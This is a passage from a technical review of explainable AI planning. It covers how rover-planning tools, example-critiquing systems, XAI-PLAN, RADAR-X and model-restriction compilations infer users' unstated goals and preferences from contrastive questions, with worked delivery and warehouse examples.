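Users seem to have wanted this stability. Bresina and colleagues observed in 2006 that people expect a small addition to a plan to cause only small changes and dislike it when the whole plan shifts. This also supports minimal change in explanations. In *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble*, Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues (2006) drew on the work of human-computer interaction specialists who had studied rover operations for 90 days. They concluded that users can find it very disconcerting when activities jump around for no apparent reason, even if the planner is correcting a violation. In the tools they designed for later Mars missions, the user has almost complete control. The planner lists violations and tries to explain them, but repairs them only on request, and it marks each activity it has moved so that the user can undo the change.

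The other remedy was to extend the language. In a research version of MAPGEN, scientists could give an activity a "sweet spot", the interval of times they liked best. Outside that interval, the value of a time fell linearly. For the spectrometer reading, the sweet spot could be exactly 12:00. The planner could then look for the schedule with the highest total value.

Bresina and colleagues tested this approach on 500 artificial problems, each with 40 activities to fit between 10:00 and 16:00. Using preferences to guide the planner's ordering decisions improved the schedules, but the benefit shrank as the activities became longer and the constraints more numerous. An extra optimization step at the end also helped much less with longer activities, and it added about 41% to the computing time on average. The test had no human users and the preferences were random, but the results suggest that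 adding a preference to the model may achieve little when the schedule is already tight, as it often was for the rovers, because the planner has little room to satisfy it.

### Explanations with hundreds of constraints

Bresina and colleagues thought the clearest lesson of the deployment was the need for better explanations. Operators especially needed to know why the planner could not do something, such as insert an activity at a particular time.

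MAPGEN could already produce a kind of explanation called a minimal nogood, a set of conflicting constraints that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. Operators found nogoods useful while editing constraints. During planning, only the developers used them, to debug the system, because a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints, too many for an operator to read when working to a deadline.

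The nogoods grew so long partly because they included orderings that the planner had chosen arbitrarily. Suppose the planner has put activity A before activity B because the two must not overlap. Nobody asked for this order. When the operator later tries to add C, its constraints may clash with that order and with many others like it. Each activity also consists of smaller steps, and if an activity's duration contributes to the contradiction, the nogood includes all the constraints on those steps as well.

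Bresina and colleagues compressed the nogoods in two stages. They first replaced an activity's internal steps with a single statement of its duration, wherever the steps mattered only because of how long they took. They then merged chains of durations and scientists' constraints, which the operator should already know, into single items. This made the planner's own ordering decisions easier to see. On examples from the mission, the two stages together typically reduced a nogood to about a tenth of its original length.

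A nogood of 300 constraints would therefore still have about 30 items. Bresina and colleagues did not report testing whether operators understood the shorter versions, and they acknowledged that a merged item might itself be mystifying. They proposed letting users expand such items on demand. The original nogoods were already logically minimal, since none of their constraints was superfluous, but this did not make them readable.

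Even a readable nogood would have answered only some of the operators' questions. They also wanted to ask what they would have to remove to gain more time for the rover's arm, or which parts of a large panorama would still fit into the plan. These questions are about trade-offs, and someone who asks them may still be deciding what they want.

### Planning before the preferences are settled

Smith worked at the same NASA research centre as MAPGEN's designers. His main argument in 2012 was that researchers were wrong to treat planning as a separate step that begins once people have stated all their goals and preferences.

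During the first year of the rover mission, geologists, atmospheric scientists, biologists and engineers met every Martian night to choose the next day's activities. According to Smith, the scientists did not begin with a clear idea of what the rover could achieve, what their goals should be or how much each goal was worth. They worked these out by proposing and examining options, then passed a set of primary and secondary goals to the operator. The planning software, MAPGEN, was used only after that. Smith wanted scientists to have a planner during the discussion, so that they could look at a plan, keep the parts they liked and ask for a different version of the rest.

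For this, scientists would need a convenient way to restrict the next plan. In Smith's examples, they might tell the planner to keep activities A, B and C but do A before 4pm and B before C, or to avoid doing both D and E unless there is energy to spare after the primary goals. He thought PDDL3 preferences might express such restrictions, but only awkwardly. The planner would also have to offer several plans that differ in important ways, for instance because they assume different values for the goals. There is no single best plan until the scientists have settled those values.

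They would also need answers to their questions. Smith's examples include why activity A is in the plan, why A comes before B, what would happen if A were delayed until 4pm, why the plan leaves out goal G, and why it doesn't satisfy preference P. Causal links can explain why A is in the plan. For most of the other questions, Smith thought the planner would have to change the plan or solve the problem again with an added constraint, and compare the results. A good answer to the question about 4pm might be that the delay would push back three later activities, so the rover could no longer photograph a certain rock in direct sunlight.

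Only some of these questions could reveal a preference missing from the model. Someone who asks why the plan doesn't satisfy P is asking about a preference that the problem already contains. The question about 4pm is more likely to reveal a missing one, because the scientist may have an unrecorded reason for preferring that time. The sample answer could also prompt a new preference if the scientist had never considered the lighting on that rock.

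Smith's paper sets out a research agenda and contains no experiment. It also isn't independent of the reports on MAPGEN, since he thanks Bresina, Morris and Barrett for their insights into rover planning. Kichkaylo, vanBuskirk and colleagues offer some outside support in *Mixed-Initiative Planning for Space Exploration Missions*, where they note that human experts evaluate many alternatives even when they produce only a master plan and a backup. That fits Smith's description, although experts could also compare alternatives without changing their preferences. Showing that preferences change during planning would require recording what the scientists wanted before and after they saw the plans, and none of these accounts includes such a record.

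### Learning preferences from criticism

Smith compared the process he had in mind to example-critiquing, a method for helping people choose from a catalogue. The system shows the user a few options, adds each of the user's criticisms to its model of their preferences, and searches again. People often find it easier, for example, to say what is wrong with a particular flat than to describe the one they want.

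Viappiani and colleagues illustrate the method with a student looking for somewhere to live. These are four of the seven options:

| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

At first the student asks only for a low rent, so the system shows option 1. She sees that it is furnished and says she would prefer an unfurnished place, and the system shows option 3. She then says she wants to be within 10 minutes of the university, and the system finds option 4, which suits her best.

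The system needs to store her earlier criticisms. A simpler system would consider only the latest criticism and pick the option that meets it and is most similar to the current one. It would go from option 3 to option 7, which is near enough to the university, and return to option 3 when she complained about the rent. She could alternate between the two without ever seeing option 4.

Letting the user choose what to criticise also helps avoid the false preferences that a fixed list of questions can produce. If the system asked the student whether she wanted a room, a studio or an apartment, she might say an apartment because apartments are usually unfurnished. The system would then record a preference for apartments that she doesn't have and steer her away from the studio.

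The method can still miss preferences when all the options shown are alike, as happened with the notebook computers. Viappiani and colleagues therefore added suggestions, which are options that are not the best under the stated preferences but would probably become the best if the user stated one more. For a student who has mentioned only rent, option 4 is a good suggestion. It costs more than option 1, but it becomes a serious candidate if she also wants a studio, an unfurnished place or a short journey.

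An online trial tested the suggestions with 63 students looking for real accommodation. Those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to the ones they had started with, compared with 0.64 for those who did not. Both groups went through about three rounds of criticism.

A supervised study measured how many of 40 students found the flat they still liked best after going through all 100. In one group, 45% found it using the tool without suggestions, and 80% did when they then used the version with suggestions. Practice may explain some of this gain but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the other group reached 72% with suggestions from the start, then fell slightly to 67% without them. The fairest comparison is between the two groups' first attempts, 45% against 72%. With only about 20 people in each group, this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical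 significance. The results are consistent with an earlier comparison in *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani, 2006), where example-critiquing was almost three times as accurate as filling in a form and took slightly more effort.

Unlike the rover reports, these experiments provide a controlled comparison, but choosing a flat is much simpler than planning a rover's day. Smith pointed out that the scientists generally focus on parts of a plan that they want to keep or change, rather than picking one plan over another. Their preferences depend on the state of the rover, the resources available and the other goals under consideration.

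The suggestions of Viappiani and colleagues also depart from minimum perturbation, because they deliberately include options that are not the best match so far. MAPGEN shows the schedule closest to the one the user already has, which protects the preferences behind it but gives the user few chances to discover new ones. A planner that made suggestions like those of Viappiani and colleagues would have to move activities that the user had just put in place.

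The method is also harder to apply to plans because the property a user cares about may not have been defined. The housing catalogue already had a column for whether a flat was furnished before the student mentioned it, but nobody has defined a property for keeping a truck in reserve in the delivery problem. A planner could show the user a plan in which t2 never leaves A, and the user might like it at once, but the planner would still have to work out which of the plan's many properties the user liked.

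## How a question reveals a missing goal

A user who asks a contrastive question helps the planner identify a missing goal, because the foil describes something the user wants to see in a plan. But the foil may be a single action, and users often don't say why they want it. Finding the reason requires looking at the plans that contain the foil and at how the user reacts to them.

### From a foil to a missing goal

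The inference compares two rankings of the same pair of plans. Let π be the original plan and M the metric, with lower scores being better. The user proposes a foil φ, and the planner finds a plan π′ that contains it. Suppose that

M(π′) ≥ M(π),

so the alternative is no better than the original by the stated metric. If the user understands both plans and still wants π′, the metric alone can't account for that choice. The user must be judging at least partly by something else, such as a missing goal, a missing preference or a different metric. A tie also counts as evidence, because a user who insists on one of two plans with equal scores cares about a difference that M ignores.

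The inference fails if the alternative plan scores better than the original, because then the planner missed a better plan. Krarup and colleagues tested a planner with randomly generated questions, which reflected nobody's preferences, and found that many of the questions led to better plans on the harder problems. In one problem about moving and stacking crates, replacing a single action cut the makespan from 256.171 to 171.341.

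A false belief can also look like a preference. Someone who thinks the road to C passes through B may keep asking for a single truck until somebody explains that it doesn't.

A subtler failure occurs when the alternative plan contains the foil but not in the way the user meant. In Krarup and colleagues' warehouse example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets between shelves, and they must set up a shelf before unloading onto it. The original plan costs 20.003. When a user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner returns a plan costing 23.004 in which Tom sets up the shelf and the robots then carry on as before, without using it.

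Krarup and colleagues also tried requiring the user's action to contribute to a goal. The plan's cost rose to 29.003, and Tom now puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again almost immediately. This meets the requirement, but the delivery would have worked just as well without the stop. They ask whether such a requirement is reasonable, since the stated goals may not include everything the user cares about. The user might, for example, want shelf 4 ready for a delivery that isn't in the problem yet. The lower-cost plan would then be the better answer, and the fact that the action serves no stated goal would suggest that a goal is missing.

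### Loading package p1 onto truck t1

In the delivery example, much depends on how the planner builds the alternative. The original plan sends t1 to C with p2 and t2 to B with p1, finishing at 62, but the user wants to keep one truck in reserve at A.

Borgo and colleagues developed XAI-PLAN for such questions. The user selects an action in the plan, and the system lists the other actions whose preconditions hold at that point. Here the user selects "load p1 onto t2" and replaces it with "load p1 onto t1". The list contains only actions, so the user can't choose "leave t2 at A", which would have expressed the wish directly.

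XAI-PLAN can then build a new plan in four ways:

| Strategy | What it assumes the user cares about | Resulting plan | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan from the initial state and force the action | The action alone | The packages swap trucks, and both trucks leave | 62 |
| Do the same, but force the action within a time window | The action and its timing | The same plan | 62 |
| Plan from the state after the action | The action and everything that came before it | t1 delivers both packages | 104 |
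| Plan separately before and after the action | The action and the conditions that the later steps need | t1 delivers both packages | 104 |

To force the action from the initial state, XAI-PLAN adds a goal that the plan can achieve only by loading p1 onto t1 at A. The planner meets this goal by loading p1 onto t1 and putting p2 on t2 instead. The user gets the action they asked for, but no reserve truck. A time window stops the planner from performing the action at an irrelevant moment, such as after all the other goals have been met, but it makes no difference here.

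The user probably pictured p1 joining p2 on t1. Planning from the state after the action preserves that context because p2 is already on t1. XAI-PLAN also forbids the planner from simply undoing the user's action. The new plan sends t1 to B and then to C, while t2 stays at A with driver d1 in it, since d1 had boarded before the user's change took effect.

Even this result was partly luck. The request to load p1 onto t1 still allows a plan that moves p2 from t1 to t2 and sends out both trucks, and a planner that minimized makespan could have chosen it. By the example's timings, that plan would finish reloading at 40 and make the last delivery by 82, compared with 104 for the one-truck plan.

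Keeping everything before the action can also preserve steps that no longer have a purpose. In a second version of the problem, driver d2 starts a 60-unit walk away from the trucks. The planner keeps the walk, although one driver is now enough, and the makespan rises to 186. (The printed plan also leaves t1 idle from 124 to 144 for no apparent reason.)

To avoid this, XAI-PLAN plans separately before and after the user's action. It first plans from that action to the goals. It then collects the conditions that this later part needs but doesn't produce, and plans from the initial state to achieve them. In the resulting plan, d1 drives t1 and d2 stays put, for a makespan of 104. The description leaves one step unclear, because d2 was the driver in t1 when the user intervened, so a literal reading would still require the walk.

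The version with the walk also shows how a poor alternative can mislead. Borgo and colleagues don't print the original plan for this version, but if the planner used the same two-truck plan after the walk, the makespan would be 62 + 62 = 124. An alternative with a makespan of 186 would then make the user seem willing to accept a delay of 62 for some unstated reason. But the one-truck plan takes 104, so the user may just have noticed a plan that beats the original on the planner's own metric. No plan in which d2 delivers a package can match the one-truck plan, since walking, boarding, driving and unloading take at least 60 + 10 + 30 + 10 = 110.

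Separate planning can also lose the context. Suppose the user had objected to the plan's first loading action, which puts p2 on t1. The relevant context would then be the loading of p1 that comes next, and the state before the user's change doesn't include it. Borgo and colleagues leave identifying the relevant context to future work.

### One action, several possible goals

Chakraborti and colleagues, in their survey of explainable planning, describe the question of why a plan lacks some action as a partial foil, which stands for every plan containing that action. Those plans can differ in many ways, and the user may care about any of the differences. These are some of the goals that could lie behind the request to load p1 onto t1:

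| Possible missing goal | Packages swapped (62) | One truck, d2 driving (104) | One truck, d1 driving (104) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep t2 in reserve at A | No | Yes, with d1 on board | Yes |
| Keep p1 off t2, perhaps because t2 is dirty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send t1 to B, perhaps for its next job | Yes | Yes, on the way to C | Yes, on the way to C |
| Have d2 deliver p1, perhaps because the customer knows d2 | Yes | Yes | No |
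| Keep the packages together for as long as possible | No | Yes, as far as B | Yes, as far as B |
| Leave a driver free for other work | No | Only if d1 gets out of t2 | Yes |

The trucks drive for a total of 60 time units in all three plans. A user who prefers the alternative because they want to save fuel has therefore misjudged it, unless the trucks differ in fuel consumption or have to return to A.

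The user's reactions narrow the list. Someone who is happy with the swapped packages can't have wanted a reserve truck. Someone who rejects the swap but accepts either one-truck plan might want the reserve, a free driver or the packages kept together. To test whether the user wants the packages kept together, the planner could offer a plan in which t1 makes two trips from A with one package each time, which keeps t2 in reserve but splits the packages.

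### RADAR-X: foils as evidence of preferences

*RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that treats foils as evidence of the user's latent, or unstated, preferences. The user gives a foil as a partial plan, a set of actions and the order in which they must occur. The dispatcher could therefore ask for "load p2 onto t1, then load p1 onto t1" instead of relying on the planner to guess the context.

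In the main example, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, has to put out a small fire. The system's plan deploys small fire engines and has the chief address the media. The chief had expected more, and proposes a foil with four actions: deploy small engines, deploy big engines, post on social media and address the media. The chief doesn't know that, in the system's model, deploying the small engines rules out deploying the big ones, or that posting on social media rules out addressing the media afterwards.

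This foil contains both a misunderstanding and a preference. To address the misunderstanding, RADAR-X uses a form of model reconciliation that finds the fewest corrections to the chief's beliefs needed to show that the foil is impossible. One correction is enough here, and the system chooses the one about social media. But the chief may still want the big engines or the post, so RADAR-X also offers three ways to find a revised plan.

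It can look for the nearest plan, the one that uses as much of the foil as possible. For each action in the foil, the planner may either perform it at its normal cost or skip it at a much higher cost, K. It must deal with all of them in the given order. It then minimizes

(cost of the actions performed) + K × (number of foil actions skipped).

If K is large enough, the optimal plan skips as few of the user's actions as possible. In the example, the nearest plan keeps the small engines and the media address, both already in the original plan, and skips the two additions that Valmeekam and colleagues interpret as the chief's latent preferences. Any plan with one action from each incompatible pair would have skipped the same number, so counting skipped actions can't show which one the chief would like best. Valmeekam and colleagues recognize that a user may value the skipped actions more, and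 let the user edit the result.

The other two approaches ask the user to choose. One presents conflict sets, which are groups of foil actions that no valid plan can contain together. RADAR-X finds them by searching subsets of the foil, smallest first, for those that make the problem unsolvable. The chief sees two conflict sets, a pair of actions for the engines and a pair for the media, and drops an action from each. The other approach presents plausible sets, which are subsets of the foil that fit into a valid plan but would no longer fit if another foil action were added. RADAR-X finds these by starting with the whole foil and removing actions. This example has four plausible sets, each containing one action from each pair, and the chief picks one.

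Plausible sets show the user complete combinations, which helps if the value of one action depends on another, but there can be far more of them. With k separate pairs of incompatible actions, there are k conflict sets and 2ᵏ plausible sets, so with six pairs the user would face either six simple choices or one choice among 64 options. Finding either kind of set can be slow, because a foil of n actions has 2ⁿ subsets. For the four-action foil, finding the conflict sets took 30.34 seconds and finding the plausible sets took 29.16 seconds. With only one conflict in the foil, the times were 8.34 and 9.12 seconds. Generating the explanation took 51.03 seconds. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these times acceptable for planning a mission, where people usually deliberate anyway.

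Their user study tested whether people raise foils at all, not whether the three approaches recover people's preferences. Each of 35 students chose a plan for a simple logistics problem. The system then showed them a different plan, which was invalid according to the information they had been given. Of the 32 who wanted an explanation, 12 asked why the system hadn't suggested their own plan, and 20 asked why it had suggested its plan. All 32 had just chosen an alternative, but a system that waits for users to raise foils would have received one from only 12 of them.

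Valmeekam and colleagues also report that 83% of participants who received the missing facts in two steps accepted the plan, compared with 42% of those who received them together. Participants chose their own type of explanation, so the groups may have differed from the start. The 42% figure is also puzzling, since it isn't a possible share of 20 people. The study created disagreement by withholding facts, so it tested correcting beliefs rather than finding preferences.

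RADAR-X also assumes that the user and the system have the same goals. It learns which actions the user wants to keep, but not what the user wants to achieve with them. That is enough to revise the current plan, but a later problem may require different actions to serve the same purpose.

### Goals the user thought unavoidable

Some users never mention a goal because they think every plan will achieve it. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2026) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and assumes that any route crosses the river and passes through the city centre, which they would like to see. The metro route reaches the museum but misses both.

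Tulli and colleagues look for such goals without waiting for a foil. They start from the stated task and a set of models the user might have in mind. In these models an action can have several outcomes, so the solution is not a fixed sequence of actions but a policy, which assigns an action to every state. A bottleneck is a state that every successful route to the goal passes through. The implicit subgoals, the states the user wants to visit but hasn't mentioned, must be among the bottlenecks of the user's model.

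The method works as follows:

1. For each possible user model, find the bottlenecks. To test a state, the algorithm gives a reward for reaching the goal and a larger penalty for visiting that state. If the best policy still has a positive value, some route avoids the state, so it isn't a bottleneck.
2. Combine the bottlenecks from all the models into one set of candidates.
3. Find the largest groups of candidates that the robot can achieve together. The algorithm tries the whole set and, if that fails, drops one candidate at a time and tries again.
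4. Ask the user about individual candidates until the robot either has a policy that is sure to cover every implicit subgoal or can tell that no such policy exists.

If the robot can achieve all the candidates together, it does so without asking. If the only problem is a closed bridge, it asks whether the tourist needs to cross that bridge. If the tourist says no, the robot can include all the other candidates without finding out which matter.

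To choose the best question, Tulli and colleagues minimize the expected cost of the questions still to come. If B is the set of candidates not yet asked about and K the set of confirmed subgoals, the expected cost of asking about state s is

Q(B, K, s) = C(s) + P(yes) · V(B∖{s}, K∪{s}) + P(no) · V(B∖{s}, K).

C(s) is the cost of the question, and V is the lowest expected cost from then on. V is zero once the robot can achieve everything in B and K together, or once it can't achieve the subgoals in K. In the paper's 2025 preprint, Tulli and colleagues treat yes and no answers as equally likely.

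Suppose the robot can visit the river or the city centre, but not both. It asks about the river first. If the tourist says no, the robot visits the centre and needs no further answer. If the tourist says yes, it has to ask about the centre as well. If both answers are equally likely, the expected number of questions is 1 + ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 1.5, compared with 2 for always asking about both. When there are candidates the robot can't reach, Tulli and colleagues prove that asking about those first is optimal. The robot can't guarantee success until it has ruled them out, so postponing those questions doesn't save anything.

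They tested the method on small grid worlds against a robot that asked about every bottleneck. In 64-square mazes, their robot asked an average of 3.2 questions instead of 11.6. In a 64-square world of four connected rooms, both robots averaged 3.2, so the savings depend heavily on the layout. The question counts are more reliable than some of the paper's percentages. For the 16-square version of the four rooms, the paper lists a reduction of 0%, although the average fell from 3.7 questions to 2.0. Calculations for the 64-square worlds took more than five minutes, which is a long time for a user to wait.

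In one study, 54 people compared a robot that asked one question with one that asked about everything (22 questions for a tour guide and five for an office assistant). They watched both robots carry out the task, and 37 (68.5%) said they would buy the one that asked less. This is good evidence that people dislike long lists of questions, but it doesn't show that the method finds goals people really have, because the researchers supplied the goals in the scenario.

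The method relies on users answering correctly, but in the study only 68.1% of participants' answers matched those needed for the best result, with an average of 4.08 mistakes each. For the question about loading coffee beans, the error rate was above 96%. Tulli and colleagues take the errors as a sign that people's models differ from the robot's, which is the situation they designed the method for. But a single wrong answer could make the robot drop a goal the user wanted, and because it asks so few questions, it has little chance of detecting the mistake.

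For the delivery problem, the method would help only some of the users who want a reserve truck. A dispatcher who believes that t2 has broken down has no reason to ask for it to stay at A, because every plan they can imagine leaves it there. A version of the method that looked for unavoidable facts, not just complete states, could detect this and prompt the dispatcher about it. A dispatcher who knows that both trucks work could imagine a plan that uses both, so keeping t2 at A wouldn't be a candidate goal. This dispatcher would reveal the goal only by objecting to the plan.

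### Showing plans or asking questions

XAI-PLAN and RADAR-X learn from a user's response to a plan, whereas Tulli and colleagues' robot asks about possible goals directly. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares these two approaches, using language models to hold the conversation. A typical simulated user asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8, but would accept 3.3 if the meals were cheap enough. The language model has to discover this trade-off and revise the request before a planner searches for a trip. It can receive only a limited number of responses in total, counting both answers to questions and reactions to plans.

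Zhang and colleagues scored each revised request by how well the plans it allowed matched the plans the user would accept. With one language model, showing users plans scored 9.7 points higher than asking about their preferences, on a scale from 0 to 100. With another, it scored 11.2 points higher. They attribute this to people rarely knowing which trade-offs they would accept until they see the options.

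The users in this comparison were simulated, although their choices agreed reasonably well with those of 20 real people in a separate check. The simulated users never mentioned numbers or thresholds, so asking "how low a rating would you accept?" could not get a precise answer. This may have made questions look less useful than they would be with a real traveller. General questions about preferences are also harder to answer than the ones Tulli and colleagues' robot asks, which concern a single state and need only a yes or no. A dispatcher may struggle to list everything that makes a good delivery plan, but can probably say whether t2 needs to stay at A, if something prompts the planner to ask.

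## Answering a question by restricting the original problem

Once a dispatcher has confirmed that t2 needs to stay at A, the planner can add this requirement to the delivery problem, solve it again and show the new plan next to the old one. It can also answer a contrastive question by adding the foil as a requirement. For "Why use t2 rather than leave it at A?", the planner searches for a plan that leaves t2 at A, and the differences between this plan and the original are the answer.

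### Every alternative still solves the original problem

Krarup and colleagues call this approach model restriction. They start with a planning problem Π and a constraint φ, which is any property that a plan either has or lacks. The restricted problem, written Π × φ, has to meet one condition: every plan for Π × φ must also be a plan for Π and must have the property φ. If Sol(Π) is the set of valid plans for Π, then

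Sol(Π × φ) ⊆ {π ∈ Sol(Π) : π has property φ}.

Restricting the problem can only remove plans. The roads, trucks, loading rules and delivery goals stay in force, so a user who likes an alternative plan can carry it out unchanged. The constraint is also temporary, so the original problem remains available for the next question. Unlike model reconciliation, restriction doesn't require anyone to decide whether the user's beliefs or the planner's model needs correcting.

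The condition doesn't limit how many suitable plans a restriction may lose. A restricted problem could lose all of them and still satisfy the condition, so when the planner finds no plan, the original problem may still have a suitable one.

A planner reads PDDL and has no separate place for φ, so the system has to express φ through ordinary facts, actions and goals, a step called compilation. Compilation adds facts that only keep records and replaces some actions with modified copies. After planning, the system restores the original action names and runs VAL, a program that steps through the plan and tests every condition against the original problem.

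In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019) consider this check crucial in safety-critical work such as drilling oil wells. Operators there may have verified the original model but have no reason to trust an altered one.

### From one question to the next

Cashmore and colleagues propose offering explanations as a service, by which they mean a wrapper around a planner that people already use. The wrapper needs access to the PDDL files and has to be able to run the planner again, but it doesn't depend on how the planner searches. A round of questioning goes like this:

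1. The user looks at a plan and wonders, for example, why a robot doesn't pick up the pallet next to it.
2. The user picks a type of question from a menu and fills in the actions, which gives a formal question such as "why does the robot drive away in this state, rather than load the pallet?"
3. The system compiles the foil into a restricted problem.
4. The original planner solves the restricted problem.
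5. VAL checks the alternative plan against the original problem.
6. The system shows both plans, marks the actions that are the same, new or missing, and gives the difference in cost.
7. The user stops or asks another question, about the original plan or any alternative.

Constraints accumulate if the user keeps asking about the latest plan, so after three questions the planner is solving ((Π × φ₁) × φ₂) × φ₃. The user can also return to an earlier plan and ask a different question, so the restricted problems form a tree with the original problem at its root.

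Krarup and colleagues point out that a user can single out any valid plan with some sequence of constraints, by replacing one action after another until only that plan is left. A user who could do that would have little need for a planner, so in practice it is more useful to combine several constraints to approximate a question the system doesn't offer. Suppose the user thinks a pallet spends too long in transit. None of the available questions limits the time between two actions, but the user can move the loading later and the unloading earlier over several rounds, until the journey is short enough or the planner finds no plan.

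Krarup and colleagues warn in their preprint that these restrictions don't generalize. A restricted problem that gives a satisfactory plan from one initial state may not do so from another. For example, a constraint that stops t2 from leaving A won't keep a truck in reserve on a day when both trucks start at B. The dispatcher's preference is still missing from the model, and someone has to add it for it to apply on other days.

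### Forcing an action and forbidding one

Krarup and colleagues demonstrate their compilations on the warehouse where the robots Tom and Jerry work. Its six shelves form a ring, and only one robot can be at a shelf at a time. Pallet p1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet p2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Tom starts at shelf 5 and Jerry at shelf 3. A robot must set up a shelf before anyone can unload there, and it can't do this while holding a pallet. In the original plan, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and then moves on to shelf 2, while Jerry delivers both pallets. The plan's makespan of 20.003 is optimal.

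Two of the compilations are mirror images. Each adds one new fact to the problem, one effect on that fact to the action in question, and one goal.

| | Forcing action a | Forbidding action a |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | "a has happened" | "a has not happened" |
| Value in the initial state | False | True |
| Extra effect of a | Makes the fact true | Makes the fact false |
| Extra goal | The fact is true at the end | The fact is true at the end |

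Suppose the user asks why Tom doesn't load p2 at shelf 6. The system replaces the loading action with a copy that has the same duration, preconditions and effects, but also records which robot loaded which pallet at which shelf. It then adds the goal "Tom has loaded p2 at shelf 6". Only that loading can make the new fact true, and nothing can make it false afterward, so a plan meets this goal exactly when it includes the loading. In the new plan, which has a cost of 23.502, Tom sets up both shelves, returns for p2 and delivers it himself.

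When an action is forbidden instead, the new fact starts out true, the action makes it false, and no action can restore it, so performing the forbidden action even once makes the goal unreachable. For example, a user might ask why Tom moves from shelf 1 to shelf 2 after setting up both shelves, since the move looks pointless. With the move forbidden, the best plan the planner found again has a cost of 23.502. Jerry can't enter shelf 1 while Tom is there, so Tom moves to let Jerry in.

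This plan is identical to the one in which the user made Tom load p2. Different foils can lead to the same alternative plan, so a user's acceptance of it doesn't show which of its features the user wanted.

The wish for a reserve truck can be added to the delivery problem in this form. If the roads from A lead only to B and C, t2 can leave A in four ways, since there are two destinations and two drivers. The dispatcher could forbid these four actions one at a time, or a modeller could add a single fact, "t2 has never left A", that all four make false. Either way, t1 has to make both deliveries, as it did in the plans with a makespan of 104.

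The other compilations replace an action, change the order of two actions or limit when an action can happen. The planner can satisfy constraints on order and timing by leaving the action out. For example, when the user asks why Jerry delivers p1 before p2 rather than after, the alternative plan has Jerry deliver p2 and Tom deliver p1, so Jerry's deliveries can't be in the wrong order. Likewise, when the user asks to restrict Jerry's delivery of p2 to between 11 and 13, Tom delivers it instead, well after 13. A user who wants the action to stay in the plan has to force its inclusion as well.

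### Tom picks up the pallet and puts it down

A plan can also include the action the user asked for without addressing the user's question. Cashmore and colleagues show this with an earlier version of the warehouse, in which the robots scan shelves instead of setting them up. The user notices that Tom scans shelf 6 and then drives to shelf 1, leaving p2 behind, and asks why Tom doesn't pick it up.

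The system treats this as a request to replace one action in a particular state. Like one of XAI-PLAN's strategies, it keeps the original plan up to that point and replans from the state after the user's action. Jerry is still driving when Tom finishes loading, so the new problem must also include Jerry's arrival time. Tom finishes at 6.001 and Jerry arrives at 7.000, which is 0.999 later. The 2019 formula gives 2.999 because it counts from the start of the loading. Krarup and colleagues later changed the formula to count from the end. If the user's action breaks a condition that must hold throughout an action still in progress, only the final check with VAL detects it.

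These are the plans in the 2019 paper:

| Plan | What Tom does | What Jerry does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Scans shelves 6 and 1, then moves to shelf 2 | Delivers p1 and p2 | 20.003 |
| Tom loads p2 instead of driving off | Scans shelf 6, picks up p2, puts it down, scans shelf 1, then moves to shelf 2 | Delivers p1 and p2 | 23.504 |
| Tom has to unload p2 at shelf 1 | Scans shelves 6 and 1, returns for p2 and delivers it | Delivers p1 | 21.505 |

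In the plan that answers the user's question, Tom puts the pallet straight back. Nobody has scanned shelf 1 yet, and he can't scan it while holding a pallet. The plan satisfies the constraint, but the user presumably wanted Tom to help with the delivery.

It also gives a misleading cost. The extra cost of 3.501 is almost exactly the time Tom spends picking up the pallet (2) and putting it down (1.5) while Jerry waits for shelf 6. A user might conclude that getting Tom to help adds 3.501 to the plan's cost, although he doesn't help at all in this plan.

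The user then asks whether Tom should have taken the pallet to its destination. The system forces the action "Tom unloads p2 at shelf 1", and Tom delivers the pallet at an extra cost of only 1.502. But the new plan no longer meets the user's first request. Tom again drives to shelf 1 before loading anything, although constraints are supposed to accumulate.

The added cost of 1.502 also depends on whether the model requires Tom to wait at each shelf. In the plan as printed, he drives away from each shelf 0.001 time units after starting a scan that takes 1. In the later version of the warehouse, he waits at each shelf until he has set it up, and nearly the same plan costs 23.502, which is 3.499 more than the original. The two waits account for the difference between 1.502 and 3.499.

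### Why it is hard to make an action matter

Cashmore and colleagues suggest several repairs. The system could use existing algorithms to look for redundant actions in each alternative plan, and keep searching until the user's action contributes to a goal. It could speed up this search by ruling out other ways of reaching the goals, for instance by forbidding whichever action achieved the goal instead, although how to choose such prohibitions automatically was an open question. The user could also rule out alternatives by adding "and don't use actions C or D either".

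Ideally, the compilation would guarantee that the forced action helps achieve the real goals. Cashmore and colleagues suspected that this was impossible. Forcing an action into a plan takes only one artificial effect and one artificial goal, but neither connects the action to the real goals.

Krarup and colleagues later found a partial solution that marks facts. The user's action produces a marked copy of every fact it makes true. Every other action gets an extra version for each of its preconditions. That version requires the marked copy of the precondition and produces marked copies of the action's effects. The plan must end with at least one goal whose marked copy is also true, so an unbroken chain of causal links has to run from the user's action to a goal.

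Tom's pallet shows why this isn't enough. When Tom loads p2, the fact "Tom has p2" gets a mark. Putting the pallet down requires that fact, so "p2 is at shelf 6" gets a mark too. Jerry needs p2 to be at shelf 6 before he can load it, and his delivery achieves a goal. The trail is complete, so the useless plan passes the test.

Removing one action at a time doesn't expose the problem either. Without the loading, the plan fails because Tom can't put down a pallet he isn't holding. The loading and unloading are both unnecessary, but they have to be removed together. Krarup and colleagues' compilation produced the pointless stop at shelf 4 in their own example for the same reason.

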